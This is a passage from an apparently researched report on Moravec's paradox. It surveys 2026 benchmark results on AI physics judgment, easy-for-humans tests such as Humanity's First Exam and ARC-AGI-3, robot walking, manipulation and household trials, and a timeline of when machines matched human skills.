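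Vision-language models have trouble both showing physics and judging it. Thozhiyoor and colleagues asked four of them whether clips obeyed the rule for paired objects. Gemini 3 Flash was right 66% of the time, Gemini 3.1 Pro 55%, and a model from the Qwen family exactly 50%. Gao and colleagues cite a similar result from *Physics Question Scene Graph* (2026), in which GPT-5.5 correctly answered 88.4% of questions about the objects in generated clips but only 64.6% of those about physics. That paper also reports that models judge objects and broad actions well.

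Some of the errors come from how models receive the video and the question. In Bordes and colleagues' tests, the Gemini models took in only one frame a second, so the researchers slowed the clips. Giving models more frames usually made them less accurate, and asking for "yes" or "no" instead of 1 or 0 changed some scores considerably.

IntPhys 2 is better evidence about Moravec's paradox than these newer tests, because its violations are obvious to nearly every adult. Many adults wrongly expect a heavier block to slide faster, and few could tell whether a magnet slows a falling plate by the right amount. When Gao and colleagues had people rate the generated clips, two raters put a pair of clips in the same order only 57% of the time. A generator that fails such a test may lack physics that people learn late, in school, rather than anything an infant knows.

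### Physical knowledge or surface patterns?

Garrido and colleagues conclude that a system can learn to understand physics just by predicting video, with no built-in knowledge of objects. Their best evidence is V-JEPA's 98% score on IntPhys, a test it had not been trained on. The clips in each pair matched almost exactly, and untrained networks failed. The result held when they changed the model's size and which parts of the video they hid in training.

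The cognitive scientist Joshua Tenenbaum takes the opposite view. In *Language Is Not All You Need* (2026), he argues that brains are built from the start to model a changing world, which is how mice and children learn so much from so little. He expects systems that only learn patterns to generalise weakly and unpredictably. V-JEPA's fall from 98% to 54% on a harder version of the same test fits this expectation.

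A model can also get the right answer by reacting to the wrong part of the picture. In *Probing Where Surprise Happens*, Xu and Cai (2026) marked where and when each impossible event became visible, then measured surprise only there. One model, trained on video from children's head cameras, scored about 80% on continuity by the usual method but 54% when only the relevant patch counted, so most of its apparent success came from elsewhere in the frame. A larger V-JEPA, trained on two million videos, rose from 68% to 73%, which suggests that its surprise came from the impossible event itself.

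Xu and Cai also found that the two methods disagreed on 43 of 150 pairs (28.7%), but this was early in training, when the model got only 66 of the pairs right by the usual method. By the end of training, the two methods agreed on about 89% of pairs. Counting only the relevant patch can also mislead when a ball vanishes, because the model has no movement left to predict and its error can be lower for the impossible clip.

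Other researchers have tested whether models represent physics by training a simple classifier on the models' internal numbers. In *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims* (2026), such a classifier was right about 98% of the time when identifying which of four appearances an IntPhys 2 clip had, but only about 58% of the time when judging whether the event was possible. The two tasks differ in difficulty, so the gap doesn't measure how much of each kind of information the model holds. In *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026), classifiers trained on the internal numbers of video generators did about as well as those trained on models built to analyse video, and both were right 55% to 68% of the time.

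Training models on what children see has given mixed results. In *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data*, Su, LeGris and colleagues (2025) trained a V-JEPA model on 472 hours of video from cameras worn by three young children. It scored 50% on IntPhys 2, while three other models scored 52% to 54%. The researchers suggest that children may also need to connect what they see with their own movements. The 472 hours are a small fraction of what a child sees by age two and a half, but the models trained on far more video did hardly better.

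Aw and colleagues' model learned from the same kind of video, without any record of the children's actions, and got nearly everything right on the study's own physics test, which is much easier. A hand pushes, lifts or separates objects, and the model passes if its predicted frame is closer to the real one than an unchanged picture is. But a V-JEPA 2 model trained on the children's video did clearly worse on this test, so the learning method matters as well as the data.

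Memory could explain part of V-JEPA's failure on IntPhys 2. The model processes three or four seconds at a time, so an object hidden for longer drops out of its input. It might expect hidden objects to persist and still fail because it no longer has any trace of the object. Researchers could test this by varying only how long the object stays behind the screen in the simple scenes of the original IntPhys.

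## Questions that are easy for adults and still trip models

Some benchmarks test what adults find easy, regardless of the age at which people learn it. Adults can answer their questions in a few seconds without special knowledge, and most of the questions exist because a language model once got something similar wrong. One of them, Humanity's First Exam, which Google DeepMind published on 24 November 2026, scores models more strictly than most benchmarks because a model has to answer an easy question correctly every time.

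### Humanity's First Exam

For *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) began with mistakes that people had posted on social media after new models came out. They built a trial set of 500 prompts and sorted it into 23 basic abilities, such as counting objects, identifying colours and following a formatting instruction. They then wrote new questions for each ability. In one, the model sees some coffee mugs and must count those in front that have no steam rising from them. In another, it sees a neon sign and must give the colour of the third letter of each word, in order.

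Each question had to be easy to explain and solvable without expertise, and a wrong answer from a leading model had to look absurd. In May and June 2026 the researchers asked five models each candidate question four times and kept the question only if at least one of the 20 answers was wrong.

The finished exam has 544 prompts in 136 families of four. Each family has one original question and three variations that change the wording, objects or layout, according to Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, reports that 316 prompts include a picture and that Google keeps 432 prompts private, which limits contamination.

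A question can be easy for adults without testing a skill that children learn early. Children have to learn to read before the neon-sign question makes sense. Thirteen of the question families test whether a model follows restrictive instructions, and only four cover common sense and basic physics, such as gravity and hidden objects. The questions about counting and locating things in pictures come closest to what Moravec had in mind.

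### Right once or right every time

Benchmarks that allow several tries often count a question as solved if any one of them succeeds. With four tries, this best-case measure is called pass@4. Kelly and colleagues contrast it with pass⁴, which requires all four tries to succeed. Their strictest measure, family pass⁴, requires four right answers to each of the four questions in a family, or 16 in all. If a model has the same chance p of being right each time and its errors are independent, then

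pass@4 = 1 − (1 − p)⁴, and family pass⁴ = p¹⁶.

| Chance that one answer is right | At least one of four tries right | All four tries right | All 16 answers in a family right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 93.8% | 6.3% | 0.002% |
| 90% | 99.99% | 65.6% | 18.5% |
| 97% | almost 100% | 88.5% | 61.4% |
| 99% | almost 100% | 96.1% | 85.1% |

The top five of the 18 models scored between 96% and 98% on a single try, and all five reached 100% on the best-case measure for families. When every answer in a family had to be right, they averaged 85.8%, with scores from 80.5% to 92.4%. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest.

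A model that is right 97% of the time would get all 16 answers right in only about 61% of families if its errors were independent. The observed pass rate is much higher, so the errors must cluster. Four tries at each prompt make 2,176 answers, of which about 65 would be wrong at 97% accuracy. Errors scattered at random would make about 52 families fail. The top five models failed only about 19 families on average, or three to four errors per failed family. If the errors had come in blocks of 16, only about four families would have failed and the pass rate would have been 97%.

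Leading models, then, are not slightly careless about everything. They answer most families perfectly and stumble repeatedly on the same few.

Kelly and colleagues attribute the gap between the two measures to models being unreliable at tasks they can do. This may give models too much credit on some questions. A model that picks at random among three plausible counts has an 80% chance of being right at least once in four tries, so best-case success is weak evidence that it can count.

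The gap is far larger for weaker models. All 12 models the researchers compare scored at least 98.5% on the best-case measure, but the lowest score for getting a whole family right was 18.6%. That score corresponds to about 90% accuracy on single answers if errors are independent, and lower accuracy if they cluster.

The strict measure would be hard for people too. Adults averaged 94.1% on BabyVision, a set of children's picture puzzles. If their errors were independent, they would get 16 answers in a row right only 38% of the time. The errors probably aren't independent, since a person who has counted the mugs once will usually give the same answer again. Even so, Kelly and colleagues chose tasks that a majority of people can complete, so it would be wrong to compare the models' 85.8% with an assumed 100% for people.

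### Where the errors fall

Errors in visual perception account for 73% of the wrong answers. According to Rojas, the two largest groups are misjudging a position, direction or path (31%) and miscounting objects (23%). Pictures accompany 58% of the prompts, so on average a picture question produced at least about twice as many errors as a text question. Giving models more time to reason reduced visual errors much less than errors with text and symbols.

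This fits the results from children's puzzles, where models also had trouble following lines and counting objects. It is evidence for the weak version of Moravec's paradox, but how strong depends on the measure. The leading models have no gap left on these questions by the best-case measure, but they miss 2% to 4% on a single try.

However, researchers rarely ask a model for 16 correct answers in a row on skills people learn late, such as algebra or law. If a model made mistakes on algebra as often as on questions about mugs, the exam would show that models are unreliable in general and reveal little about the order in which they acquire skills.

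### BrainBench

Models make some mistakes almost every time. *BrainBench* (Tang, 2026) has 100 short questions whose obvious answers are wrong. For example, someone needs a boat repaired at a dock 100 metres along the shore and asks whether to walk or sail there. Models tend to recommend walking because the distance is short, and overlook that the boat has to get there too.

Eight models from the Claude and GPT families took the test in March 2026. The best, Claude Opus 4.6 with extra reasoning time, gave the right answer 80.3% of the time and answered 74 of the 100 questions correctly on every run. On the other 26 it was right only about a quarter of the time:

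(80.3 − 74) / 26 ≈ 24%.

Most of its errors were therefore consistent misreadings of particular questions rather than occasional slips. Tang states that each model answered every question ten times but also gives a total of 300 responses per model, which would mean three runs. With fewer runs, a model is more likely to miss a question every time.

Tang had no formal human baseline, and at least one expected answer is debatable. One question asks whether to google troubleshooting steps or call the provider when the internet connection is down. The expected answer is to call, but many people would google the steps over their phone's mobile network. Some of the models' failures may therefore be due to flawed questions, and there are no human answers to check this against.

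### How fast the ARC-AGI gaps closed

The ARC-AGI puzzles provide the best dated record of questions that were easy for people and hard for AI. François Chollet devised them, and the ARC Prize foundation runs them. In the first two versions, the solver sees a few coloured grids before and after a change, works out the rule and applies it to a new grid. Before releasing the second version, ARC Prize described it as "verified easy for humans, harder for AI" in *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024).

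"Easy for humans" here means that some people can solve each task without training, not necessarily that most can. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the foundation's technical report, reports that two people scored 97% and 98% on the private tasks of the first version. For the second version, between 2 and 10 members of the public tried each task, and at least two had to solve it. A task that eight out of ten people failed could in principle have qualified.

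In 2025 the best entry in ARC Prize's competition scored 24% on the second version of the test. A year later the winner scored 91.25%, as Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026*.

The third version, ARC-AGI-3, appeared in March 2026 and consists of small games without instructions. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains that the player receives a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and a list of permitted actions, but no rules or stated goal. The score compares the number of actions a model uses on each level with the number used by people playing for the first time. A model scores 100% only if it completes every level at least as efficiently as that human baseline. It loses credit for solving a level with many wasted moves, so a score of 1% doesn't mean it solved 1% of the levels.

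| Date in 2026 | Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Best model at launch | 0.51% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The 70.3% is an ARC Prize figure that the writer Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). By September, the human advantage had reversed on most levels. Greg Kamradt reports in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of them.

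The games reach the model as a grid of colour numbers, so the model doesn't need to see them in the ordinary sense. The series shows that a gap in working out unfamiliar rules can close within months, but not that gaps in seeing close as quickly. ARC-AGI has also attracted unusual attention, with 1,455 teams entering the 2025 competition, and gaps that get less attention may last longer.

### The dispute over setups

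A model plays ARC-AGI-3 through a harness, the software that passes it the game and returns its moves. In July 2026 OpenAI objected that the official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every action. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3% after OpenAI turned on two settings in its API, one that keeps the reasoning between moves and one that summarises a long history instead of cutting it off.

This score and the official 7.8% come from different sets of games, though news reports compared them. Zeng and colleagues put the model's ordinary score at 13.3% on the public games that OpenAI used, so the settings roughly tripled it, as OpenAI reported in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026).

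Chollet accepted part of the objection. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he ruled out harnesses built for the benchmark or filled with knowledge of its format. He allowed general settings that any customer can use, as long as testers state them and the cost.

ARC Prize now reports results from two setups. In the standard setup, a model keeps only the notes it chooses to write. The adapted setup preserves the model's reasoning and condenses long histories. ARC Prize says the two "answer different evaluation questions". At medium reasoning effort, GPT-6 Astra scored 38.6% in the standard setup and 98.4% in the adapted one.

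The adapted setup gives a fairer comparison with people, who remember why they made their last move. The standard setup is better for comparing models from different companies, because they all get the same interface.

Using a harness that engineers had tailored to a game they knew, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on that game but 0% on an unfamiliar one, The Decoder reports. The engineers therefore supplied much of the skill. A more general harness by Zeng and colleagues has the model write each game's rules as a program and test the program against what happens. It reached about 99% on the public games with two Claude models, but the researchers used the second model to rerun any game that scored below 80 and kept the higher result. The score is therefore a poor guide to how often a single attempt would succeed.

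### Choosing questions that models fail

Researchers who keep only the questions that models get wrong can prove that gaps exist, but not how common they are.

Suppose models always answer 900 of 1,000 easy questions correctly and get the other 100 right 80% of the time, for an overall accuracy of 98%. A filter like the one for Humanity's First Exam, which keeps only questions with at least one error in 20 answers, would discard all 900 and keep about 99 of the other 100. Models would score about 80% on the resulting benchmark. If they scored 90% on an unfiltered set of university exam questions, the easy questions would look harder for them than the exam, even though they answer 98% of the full easy set correctly. These numbers are invented, but discarding questions that models answer without error always makes the remaining set look harder than the full one.

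The filter also lets in some questions by chance. If every model answers a question correctly 97% of the time, there is a 46% chance of at least one error in 20 answers, and even at 99% the chance is 18%. When researchers retest models on such a question, it will usually look easier than it did during selection. This effect may explain part of the high single-try scores, and improvements in newer models may explain the rest.

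The choice of test models can also influence the ranking. Two of the five came from Google, two from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, so the questions were more likely to target weaknesses peculiar to Google's and Anthropic's models. Rojas (2026), in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*, reports that two OpenAI models took the first two places, ahead of Google's Gemini 4 Neon. OpenAI's models may be better at these tasks, but the selection gave them a small advantage.

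Estimating how often easy questions trip models requires knowing how many candidates the filter rejected. Kelly and colleagues built the families from 321 original questions that met all their conditions. If those came from 400 candidates, models often fail easy questions, but if they came from 40,000, such failures are rare and the researchers were good at finding them.

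## Robots: what they can do with hands and legs in laboratories and at work

None of the tests so far required a machine to touch anything. Moravec compared machines with a one-year-old, who can take a few steps and pick up a toy, and only robots can attempt those tasks. In late 2026, robots walk more steadily than a one-year-old, and in warehouses they reliably pick up thousands of kinds of goods. They are much less dependable at folding, opening and tidying things, particularly in rooms they have never entered.

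### Walking

Most modern humanoid robots learn to walk in simulation. Engineers build a virtual copy of the robot and let a neural network drive its motors. Many times a second, the network receives the angle of each joint and the tilt of the body, and outputs a target position for every joint. Engineers train the network with reinforcement learning, which gives it points for moving at the requested speed, takes points away for falling, and strengthens the movements that earn the most.

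Figure, a California company that makes humanoid robots, trained its balance controller in more than 200,000 virtual environments at once, according to the company's *Introducing Helix 02*. An hour in each adds up to almost 23 years of practice. No simulator matches a real floor exactly, so engineers randomly vary friction, weight and other conditions across the virtual copies. A network that can walk in all of them can usually walk in reality too, because real conditions are in effect one more variation.

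The method works on rough ground too. In 2022, ANYmal, a four-legged robot whose controller researchers at ETH Zurich had trained in simulation, finished an hour-long Alpine hike in about the time recommended for people. In *Where Autonomy Works*, a review for Epoch AI, Rivière and Denain (2026) mention a humanoid that walked through snow at −47 °C for several hours. Two-legged robots fall less than they used to. In AIhub's *Are humanoids the future of embodied AI?* (2026), Joydeep Biswas of the University of Texas at Austin says that people no longer have to follow the robots around, and that 55 humanoid teams entered the 2026 RoboCup, a soccer competition for robots.

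Toddlers don't set a high standard for walking. Karen Adolph and colleagues found in 2012 that children of 12 to 19 months took about 2,400 steps and fell 17 times an hour. By that standard, machines can now walk, decades after they learned to play checkers. Adults are harder to match, and Rachman, Lemon and Brady note in *What "Safe Robot" Means* (2026) that a strong wind might still knock over an advanced humanoid.

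### Why hands took longer

Rivière and Denain point out that a robot can be ten centimetres off course when it crosses a room, but not when it reaches for a glass. A foot also presses on ground that stays still, and the next step can correct a bad one. Fingers, however, move the object they touch and often hide the points of contact from the camera. Goldberg noted that small errors in simulating friction and contact make simulation a poor way to teach robots to grasp. Those errors matter much less for walking.

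Soft objects are harder for robots to handle because their shape changes with every touch. Figure's *Helix Learns to Fold Laundry* explains that a towel has no fixed shape to memorise and no single correct place to hold it, and that a slight slip of a finger can make it bunch up.

Robot hands are also a problem. According to *14 Reasons Robotics is Hard* (Newman, 2026), a human hand can bend in roughly two dozen independent ways and has about 17,000 touch sensors. Some robot hands bend in as many as 27 ways, and some companies have fitted thousands of sensors into a fingertip, but no company has made such small sensors durable enough for heavy use. Many robots use a gripper with two flat jaws instead of fingers.

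### How a robot learns from people

Robots learn to handle objects poorly in simulation, so most companies start with demonstrations. A person steers the robot's arms by remote control while a computer records the camera images, joint positions and commands. A vision-language-action model then learns to produce the commands itself. It starts as an ordinary vision-language model, so its training on text and pictures already covers things like fridges.

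One example is π0.7, which the San Francisco company Physical Intelligence released in April 2026. Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, describe a model of about five billion adjustable numbers. Four billion belong to the vision-language model and 860 million to an "action expert", which produces the movements. Training adjusts these numbers to maximise the average of

log π(aₜ:ₜ₊ₕ | oₜ₋ₜ′:ₜ, C),

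where a is the short series of movements the operator made next, o is what the robot has recently seen and felt in its joints, and C is the prompt, such as "clean up the kitchen". The model thus learns to find the operator's next movements likely. In use, it produces a short series of movements, the robot carries them out, and the model looks again.

Often several movements would work. An operator might reach round a cup on the left in one recording and on the right in another, and a model that learned the average would knock the cup over. The action expert avoids this by starting from random numbers and refining them in steps until they form one complete, plausible movement.

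Physical Intelligence also labels its recordings with their speed, a quality score from 1 to 5, and any mistakes. The model can then learn from clumsy or failed attempts without treating them as examples to copy, because the prompt can specify high quality.

Variety in training data matters as much as quantity. When Physical Intelligence trained its earlier π0.5 model without the recordings from many other homes, the robot's success rate in familiar settings fell from 83% to 57%, and the rate at which it followed instructions in unfamiliar settings fell from 94% to 33%.

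Some systems split the work between two models. Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* describes a reasoning model that talks to people and plans the steps, then passes each movement to a vision-language-action model. Any developer can use the reasoning model, but Google offers the model that moves the arms only to selected partners.

### Physical Intelligence and the Robot Olympics

The roboticist Benjie Holson proposed the "Robot Olympics", a set of household challenges with easy, medium and hard tasks in five events. Physical Intelligence attempted them as a test of Moravec's paradox. It collected demonstrations of each task, under nine hours for most, and trained its model further on them.

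Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) reports that robots completed the hardest task in three of five events. They went through a self-closing door, used a key and washed a greasy pan. In the other two events, they managed the medium task, turning a sock inside out and picking up pretend dog mess with a bag. Their grippers were too wide to fit inside a shirt sleeve, and they could peel an orange only with a metal tool, which broke the rules.

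Across the tasks, the robots succeeded in 52% of attempts and got 72% of the way through on average. The company also trained a standard vision-language model that had no earlier training on robot data. It completed none of the tasks and got 9% of the way through on average, so its earlier training on text and pictures was almost no help with physical tasks such as making a peanut butter sandwich.

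These robots mostly repeated what people had shown them. Rivière and Denain noticed that the robot turned the key to the right angle without looking at the keyhole, which suggests it had trained on those locks.

π0.7 faced a harder test. Ai and colleagues gave it 14 scenarios, each with three to six instructions, in four kitchens and two bedrooms it had not seen, and it clearly outperformed the company's older models. It also had to fold T-shirts with a pair of heavy industrial arms for which the company had no folding data. The Decoder reports that it succeeded 80% of the time.

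The researchers compared this with ten expert operators, who averaged 375 hours of experience and were also trying the task with those arms for the first time. The robot made about as much progress as they did. But the operators controlled the arms remotely, and Ai and colleagues call the arms hard to control, so the comparison does not show that the robot can match people using their own hands.

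### Chores in thirty unfamiliar homes

The largest published test in new homes comes from Figure, whose humanoids tidied toys, folded towels and made beds in 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area in September 2026. *Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델* (Park, 2026), a Korean account of the trials, gives the counts. Figure tested two versions of the model. One had first trained on Index, Figure's recordings of people doing everyday tasks, and the other started from random numbers. Both then learned the three chores from the same demonstrations, which Figure had collected elsewhere, so neither version had trained in these homes or with these toys, towels and bedding.

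| Chore | Without Index | With Index | Success per item, if errors are independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Folding four towels | 12 of 140 | 87 of 140 (62%) | 89% per towel |
| Putting 13 to 15 toys in a basket | 7 of 140 | 56 of 140 (40%) | 94% per toy |
| Making a bed (two pillows, two duvet corners) | 16 of 140 | 94 of 140 (67%) | 91% per pillow or corner |
| All three | 35 of 420 | 237 of 420 (56%) | |

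Figure gave no credit for a partly finished chore and counted any safety intervention by a person as a failure, so the scores understate how well the robot grasps objects. At a 94% success rate per toy, it would still leave at least one toy behind in most attempts. A three-year-old might do no better in practice, usually because of a lack of interest.

The sixfold improvement is less impressive than it sounds, because the version without Index had no earlier training. A model already trained on pictures or robot data would have been a stronger comparison. Figure also ran the trials itself.

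*Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* (Ticong, 2026) cites a much lower success rate of about 12%, from Stanford University's 2026 AI Index. The two figures cover different tasks, so the difference doesn't measure progress from April to September.

Google's results are harder to assess because its announcement, *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026), gives no success rates. Parada describes a humanoid that walks to a table, picks up a watering can and puts it in a bin on a low shelf. With five-fingered hands it can tie knots and seal a ziplock bag. A smaller version of the model can adapt to a new two-armed robot from fewer than 200 examples. Parada says the robots still need to move faster.

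### Tests by other groups

Research groups outside these companies often test the published models, usually to show that their own does better. *TAO-DA* (2026), for example, reports 88.4% for its own model on one-armed tasks with a real humanoid, 82.0% for Nvidia's GR00T N1.5 and 80.5% for π0.5. All three trained further on the same 9,080 demonstrations from that type of robot, and each condition had 20 trials. So grasping and placing go fairly well when a model has plenty of practice with the same robot and tasks.

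Robots perform worse when conditions change. *What Matters for World Modeling in Vision-Language-Action Models?* (2026) reports 40 trials per task on a real robot arm. A baseline model succeeded 61% of the time at two static tasks, including covering a block with a box, and 29% of the time at two dynamic ones, picking up a tomato and putting it on a plate. Training the model to predict what would happen next raised the success rates to 83% and 65%.

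Coordinating two hands is harder still. *Beyond Actions* (2026) reports that on DexJoCo, a set of 11 tasks for robot hands, the model π0.5 had an average success rate of 64% with one arm and 10% with two. The paper's own method raised the overall average from 39% to 51%, but unlocked an iPad in only 7% of attempts.

Many results rest on few trials. *Z-sight* (2026) tests a humanoid on six everyday tasks, ten times each. A robot that succeeds in seven of ten trials could have a true success rate between about 35% and 93%.

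Some researchers control the robot with a leading language model instead of a specialised one. *RobotWorld* (2026) gave five such models 84 tasks, including closing a drawer, driving across a courtyard and playing volleyball. OpenAI's Astra completed the most, with 16, and all five models failed the same 63 tasks. An Astra model also beat the median human tester on nearly all levels of the ARC-AGI-3 games, so the contrast Moravec described now exists within one family of models. However, each model had only one try per task, and at least one task, volleyball, is too hard for toddlers.

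In another test, none of ten models could plug in a charger. *Are Frontier VLM Agents Ready to Be Robot Generalists?* (2026) reports that four got the angle right but ended 12 to 16 centimetres from the socket, when the task allowed half a centimetre. Three of the four finished the same distance away, 15.94 centimetres. These three had probably never moved the charger towards the socket, so their correct angles are weak evidence of skill.

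### Robots at work

Salvador (2026) reports in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* that around five million industrial robots were operating in 2025, but most repeat one programmed movement. Rivière and Denain looked at robots that perceive and decide for themselves, and sorted tasks by how far these robots had progressed on each by February 2026.

| Stage | Tasks |
|---|---|
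| In commercial use | Picking varied goods in warehouses, underwater inspection |
| Pilot projects | Delivering food, carrying a person through a building |
| Works in the laboratory | Sorting parcels, folding basic laundry, tidying a bedroom |
| Serious limits in the laboratory | Connecting cables inside a computer, inserting keys, watering plants, cleaning a kitchen, taking out the trash |
| Only fragments shown | Cooking simple meals, assembling flat-pack furniture |

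Picking goods and tidying a bedroom both require grasping varied objects, but a company can design a warehouse around its robot. Amazon's Vulcan, which picks items from storage pods, works in an area without people and calls for help in the rare cases it can't handle. Boston Dynamics' Stretch unloads boxes from containers, but an employee has to bring it to the right place. Roboticists told Rivière and Denain that such systems succeed more than 99% of the time.

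Even a 99% success rate can be too low. Rachman and colleagues calculate that a robot with that success rate, making 10,000 movements a day, would make 100 mistakes a day.

Humanoids do similar work in factories. At BMW's plant in South Carolina, a Figure robot moved more than 90,000 metal parts in about 1,250 hours, Salvador reports. That is about one part every 50 seconds. BMW added safety barriers and improved the factory's wireless network for the trial.

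The best evidence that robots can fold steadily comes from napkins and towels. Rivière and Denain report that DYNA Robotics' system folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours with a 99.4% success rate and no human help. The company's commercial robots later folded over 200,000 towels in three months, and 99% passed a quality check. Laundries handle the same few items all day, whereas a family's laundry is more varied.

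Robots in homes and businesses still rely on remote human help. The company 1X sells its NEO humanoid for $20,000 and lets owners schedule a remote expert for chores the robot can't do alone. One of Physical Intelligence's partners uses robots to fold clothes in laundromats and homes, and remote specialists intervene when needed. Loki Robotics has run cleaning robots in eight-hour shifts, but people had to control them remotely in many unusual situations. Companies rarely publish how often people intervene, so outsiders can't tell how much of the work the robots do themselves.

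### Driverless cars

Driverless taxi companies have published more about human help. In November 2023 Kyle Vogt, then head of General Motors' robotaxi company Cruise, wrote that staff were remotely assisting its cars 2% to 4% of the time. In February 2026 Waymo told a US senator that it had about 70 remote assistants on duty at any moment for some 3,000 cars. If all the cars were on the road and every assistant were helping one, 2.3% of the fleet would be getting help. Assistants mostly respond to requests for guidance from a car, such as how to get around a blocked lane, and do not steer it.

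People learn to drive in their teens or later, but driving depends on seeing and moving, which Moravec thought hard for machines. Driverless taxis now carry paying passengers in several cities. A car only has to touch the road, so its software avoids the problem that makes hands difficult for robots, which is predicting how an object will slip or bend.

### What a video can show

Most people know robots from videos, and companies choose which videos to release. Newman points out that a clip may show the one success in 100 attempts, in a room arranged to avoid whatever the robot can't do, with cuts that hide slow or failed movements. Suppose a robot succeeds at a task 10% of the time. If its makers film 20 attempts, the chance of at least one perfect clip is

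1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88%.

Footage of robots may also hide human help. At a Tesla event in October 2024, according to Understanding AI, Optimus robots served drinks and Elon Musk told guests that the robots were "not a canned video". Within days, news reports revealed that staff had remotely controlled some of the robots' actions.

Viewers also read too much into a human shape. Jonathan Hurst, cofounder of Agility Robotics, says in Ars Technica's *The skeptic’s guide to humanoid robots going viral on the Internet* (2026) that a dancing robot arm just seems cool, while a humanoid doing the same dance misleads people about its other abilities. A person who can do a martial arts routine can certainly open a door, but a robot may have practised only the routine.

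Long, uncut recordings are better evidence. The company Figure showed a robot sorting parcels for an hour, with about 95% accuracy and at a quarter of a worker's speed. The recording showed the robot's occasional struggles, but it covered only a narrow range of parcels.

### Brooks's case against today's humanoids

Rodney Brooks, who attributed the paradox partly to what early AI researchers found difficult, thinks humanoid robot companies are making a mistake about touch. In *Parallels between Generative AI and Humanoid Robots* (2025), he writes that they gather data by paying people to do manual tasks and filming them, or having them wear gloves that record finger movements and sometimes forces.

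In his September 2025 essay *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, Brooks argues that such recordings leave out most of what makes people dexterous. He cites an experiment in which a woman lit a match easily, then took several times as long after researchers numbed her fingertips. She could still see the match and move her fingers, but could not feel what she was doing.

Brooks also questions the analogy with language models. He thinks learning from raw data worked for speech and pictures because engineers had already spent decades developing good ways to record and compress sound and images for people. Nobody has done this for touch, and more video will not help if none of it contains the necessary signal. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) quotes him calling the idea of humanoids as all-purpose assistants "pure fantasy thinking". Brooks also has a commercial interest in the question, since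 he cofounded Robust.AI, which makes warehouse robots on wheels.

The companies answer mainly by spending money and reporting results. Koetsier (2026) writes in *Figure's Billion-Dollar Physical AI Bet Delivered A 6X Jump* that Figure will spend a billion dollars in a year paying people to film themselves doing chores. Figure reports in *Project Go-Big* that a robot learned to navigate cluttered homes from human video alone. Physical Intelligence's robot used a key, a task Holson had called "a crazy hard precision skill especially without any force sensing". Rachman and colleagues report that Jie Tan, a robotics director at Google DeepMind, expects robots in daily life within five to ten years.

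Some robot makers are closer to Brooks's view. Marc Theermann, chief strategy officer at Boston Dynamics, told a reporter that he wasn't sure the company believed in humanoids in the home "in the foreseeable future" (quoted in Longreads, 2025). Nicolaus Radford, head of the humanoid maker Persona AI, considers help around the home far beyond what robots can do now, according to TechSpot.

The 2026 results are evidence that robots can learn useful skills from recordings of people. With everything else held constant, Index raised Figure's success rate in new homes from 8% to 56%. But Brooks's claim is about dexterity, and Figure's three chores require little of it. A robot can see whether a towel is flat or a toy is in the basket. π0.5 succeeded only about 10% of the time on DexJoCo's two-armed tasks, which require both hands to work together. Figure has also added touch sensors to its robot's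 fingertips and cameras to its palms, which suggests that its engineers don't think a view from the head is enough.

Low scores on these tasks don't show that Brooks is right, because more training might raise them. Narayanan also warns against taking comfort from slow progress in robotics. A fairer test would train two copies of the same robot hand on the same videos, one with working touch sensors and one without, and then have both button a shirt or find a key in a pocket. If the hand without touch eventually did as well as a person, Brooks would be wrong.

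## The order in which machines reached human skills, and whether language models have weakened the paradox

Moravec's paradox is a claim about the order in which machines acquire human skills, so the table lists when they caught up with people at each one. A machine has caught up when it beats ordinary players or comes within about two percentage points of adults on a particular test. Most adults never learn olympiad or research mathematics, so there the comparison is with the best people. Because the dates depend on the criterion, the last column gives the year under another reasonable criterion. The ages are approximate.

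| Skill | Age when people acquire it | Year | What the machine did | Another criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telling faces apart | First year | 2014 | Matched news photographs of strangers about as well as adults | 2007: posed portraits in changing light |
| Naming objects | 1 to 2 | 2014 | Came within two points of a practised person | 2015: beat that person |
| Conversation | 3 to 4 | 2025 | Passed for human in short text chats at least as often as real people | 2014: fooled a third of judges |
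| Winograd schemas (pronoun puzzles) | 5 to 7 | 2019 | Came within two points of adults on the original set | Later: a larger set with fewer giveaways |
| Checkers | 6 to 8 | 1959 | Beat the amateur who wrote the program | 1994: took the world title |
| Chess | 7 to 9 | 1967 | Beat amateurs in tournaments | 1997: beat the world champion |
| Transcribing speech | 9 to 11 | 2016 | Equalled professional transcribers on phone calls | 2017: equalled a more careful team |
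| School exams | 17 to 18 | 2023 | Beat the average student on the SAT | 1961: solved college calculus problems |
| Olympiad mathematics | Late teens, for a few dozen people a year | 2025 | Reached a gold-medal score within the time limit | 2024: reached silver, taking days |
| Riemann hypothesis | Nobody had proved it | 2026 | Proved it | – |

### How the dates move

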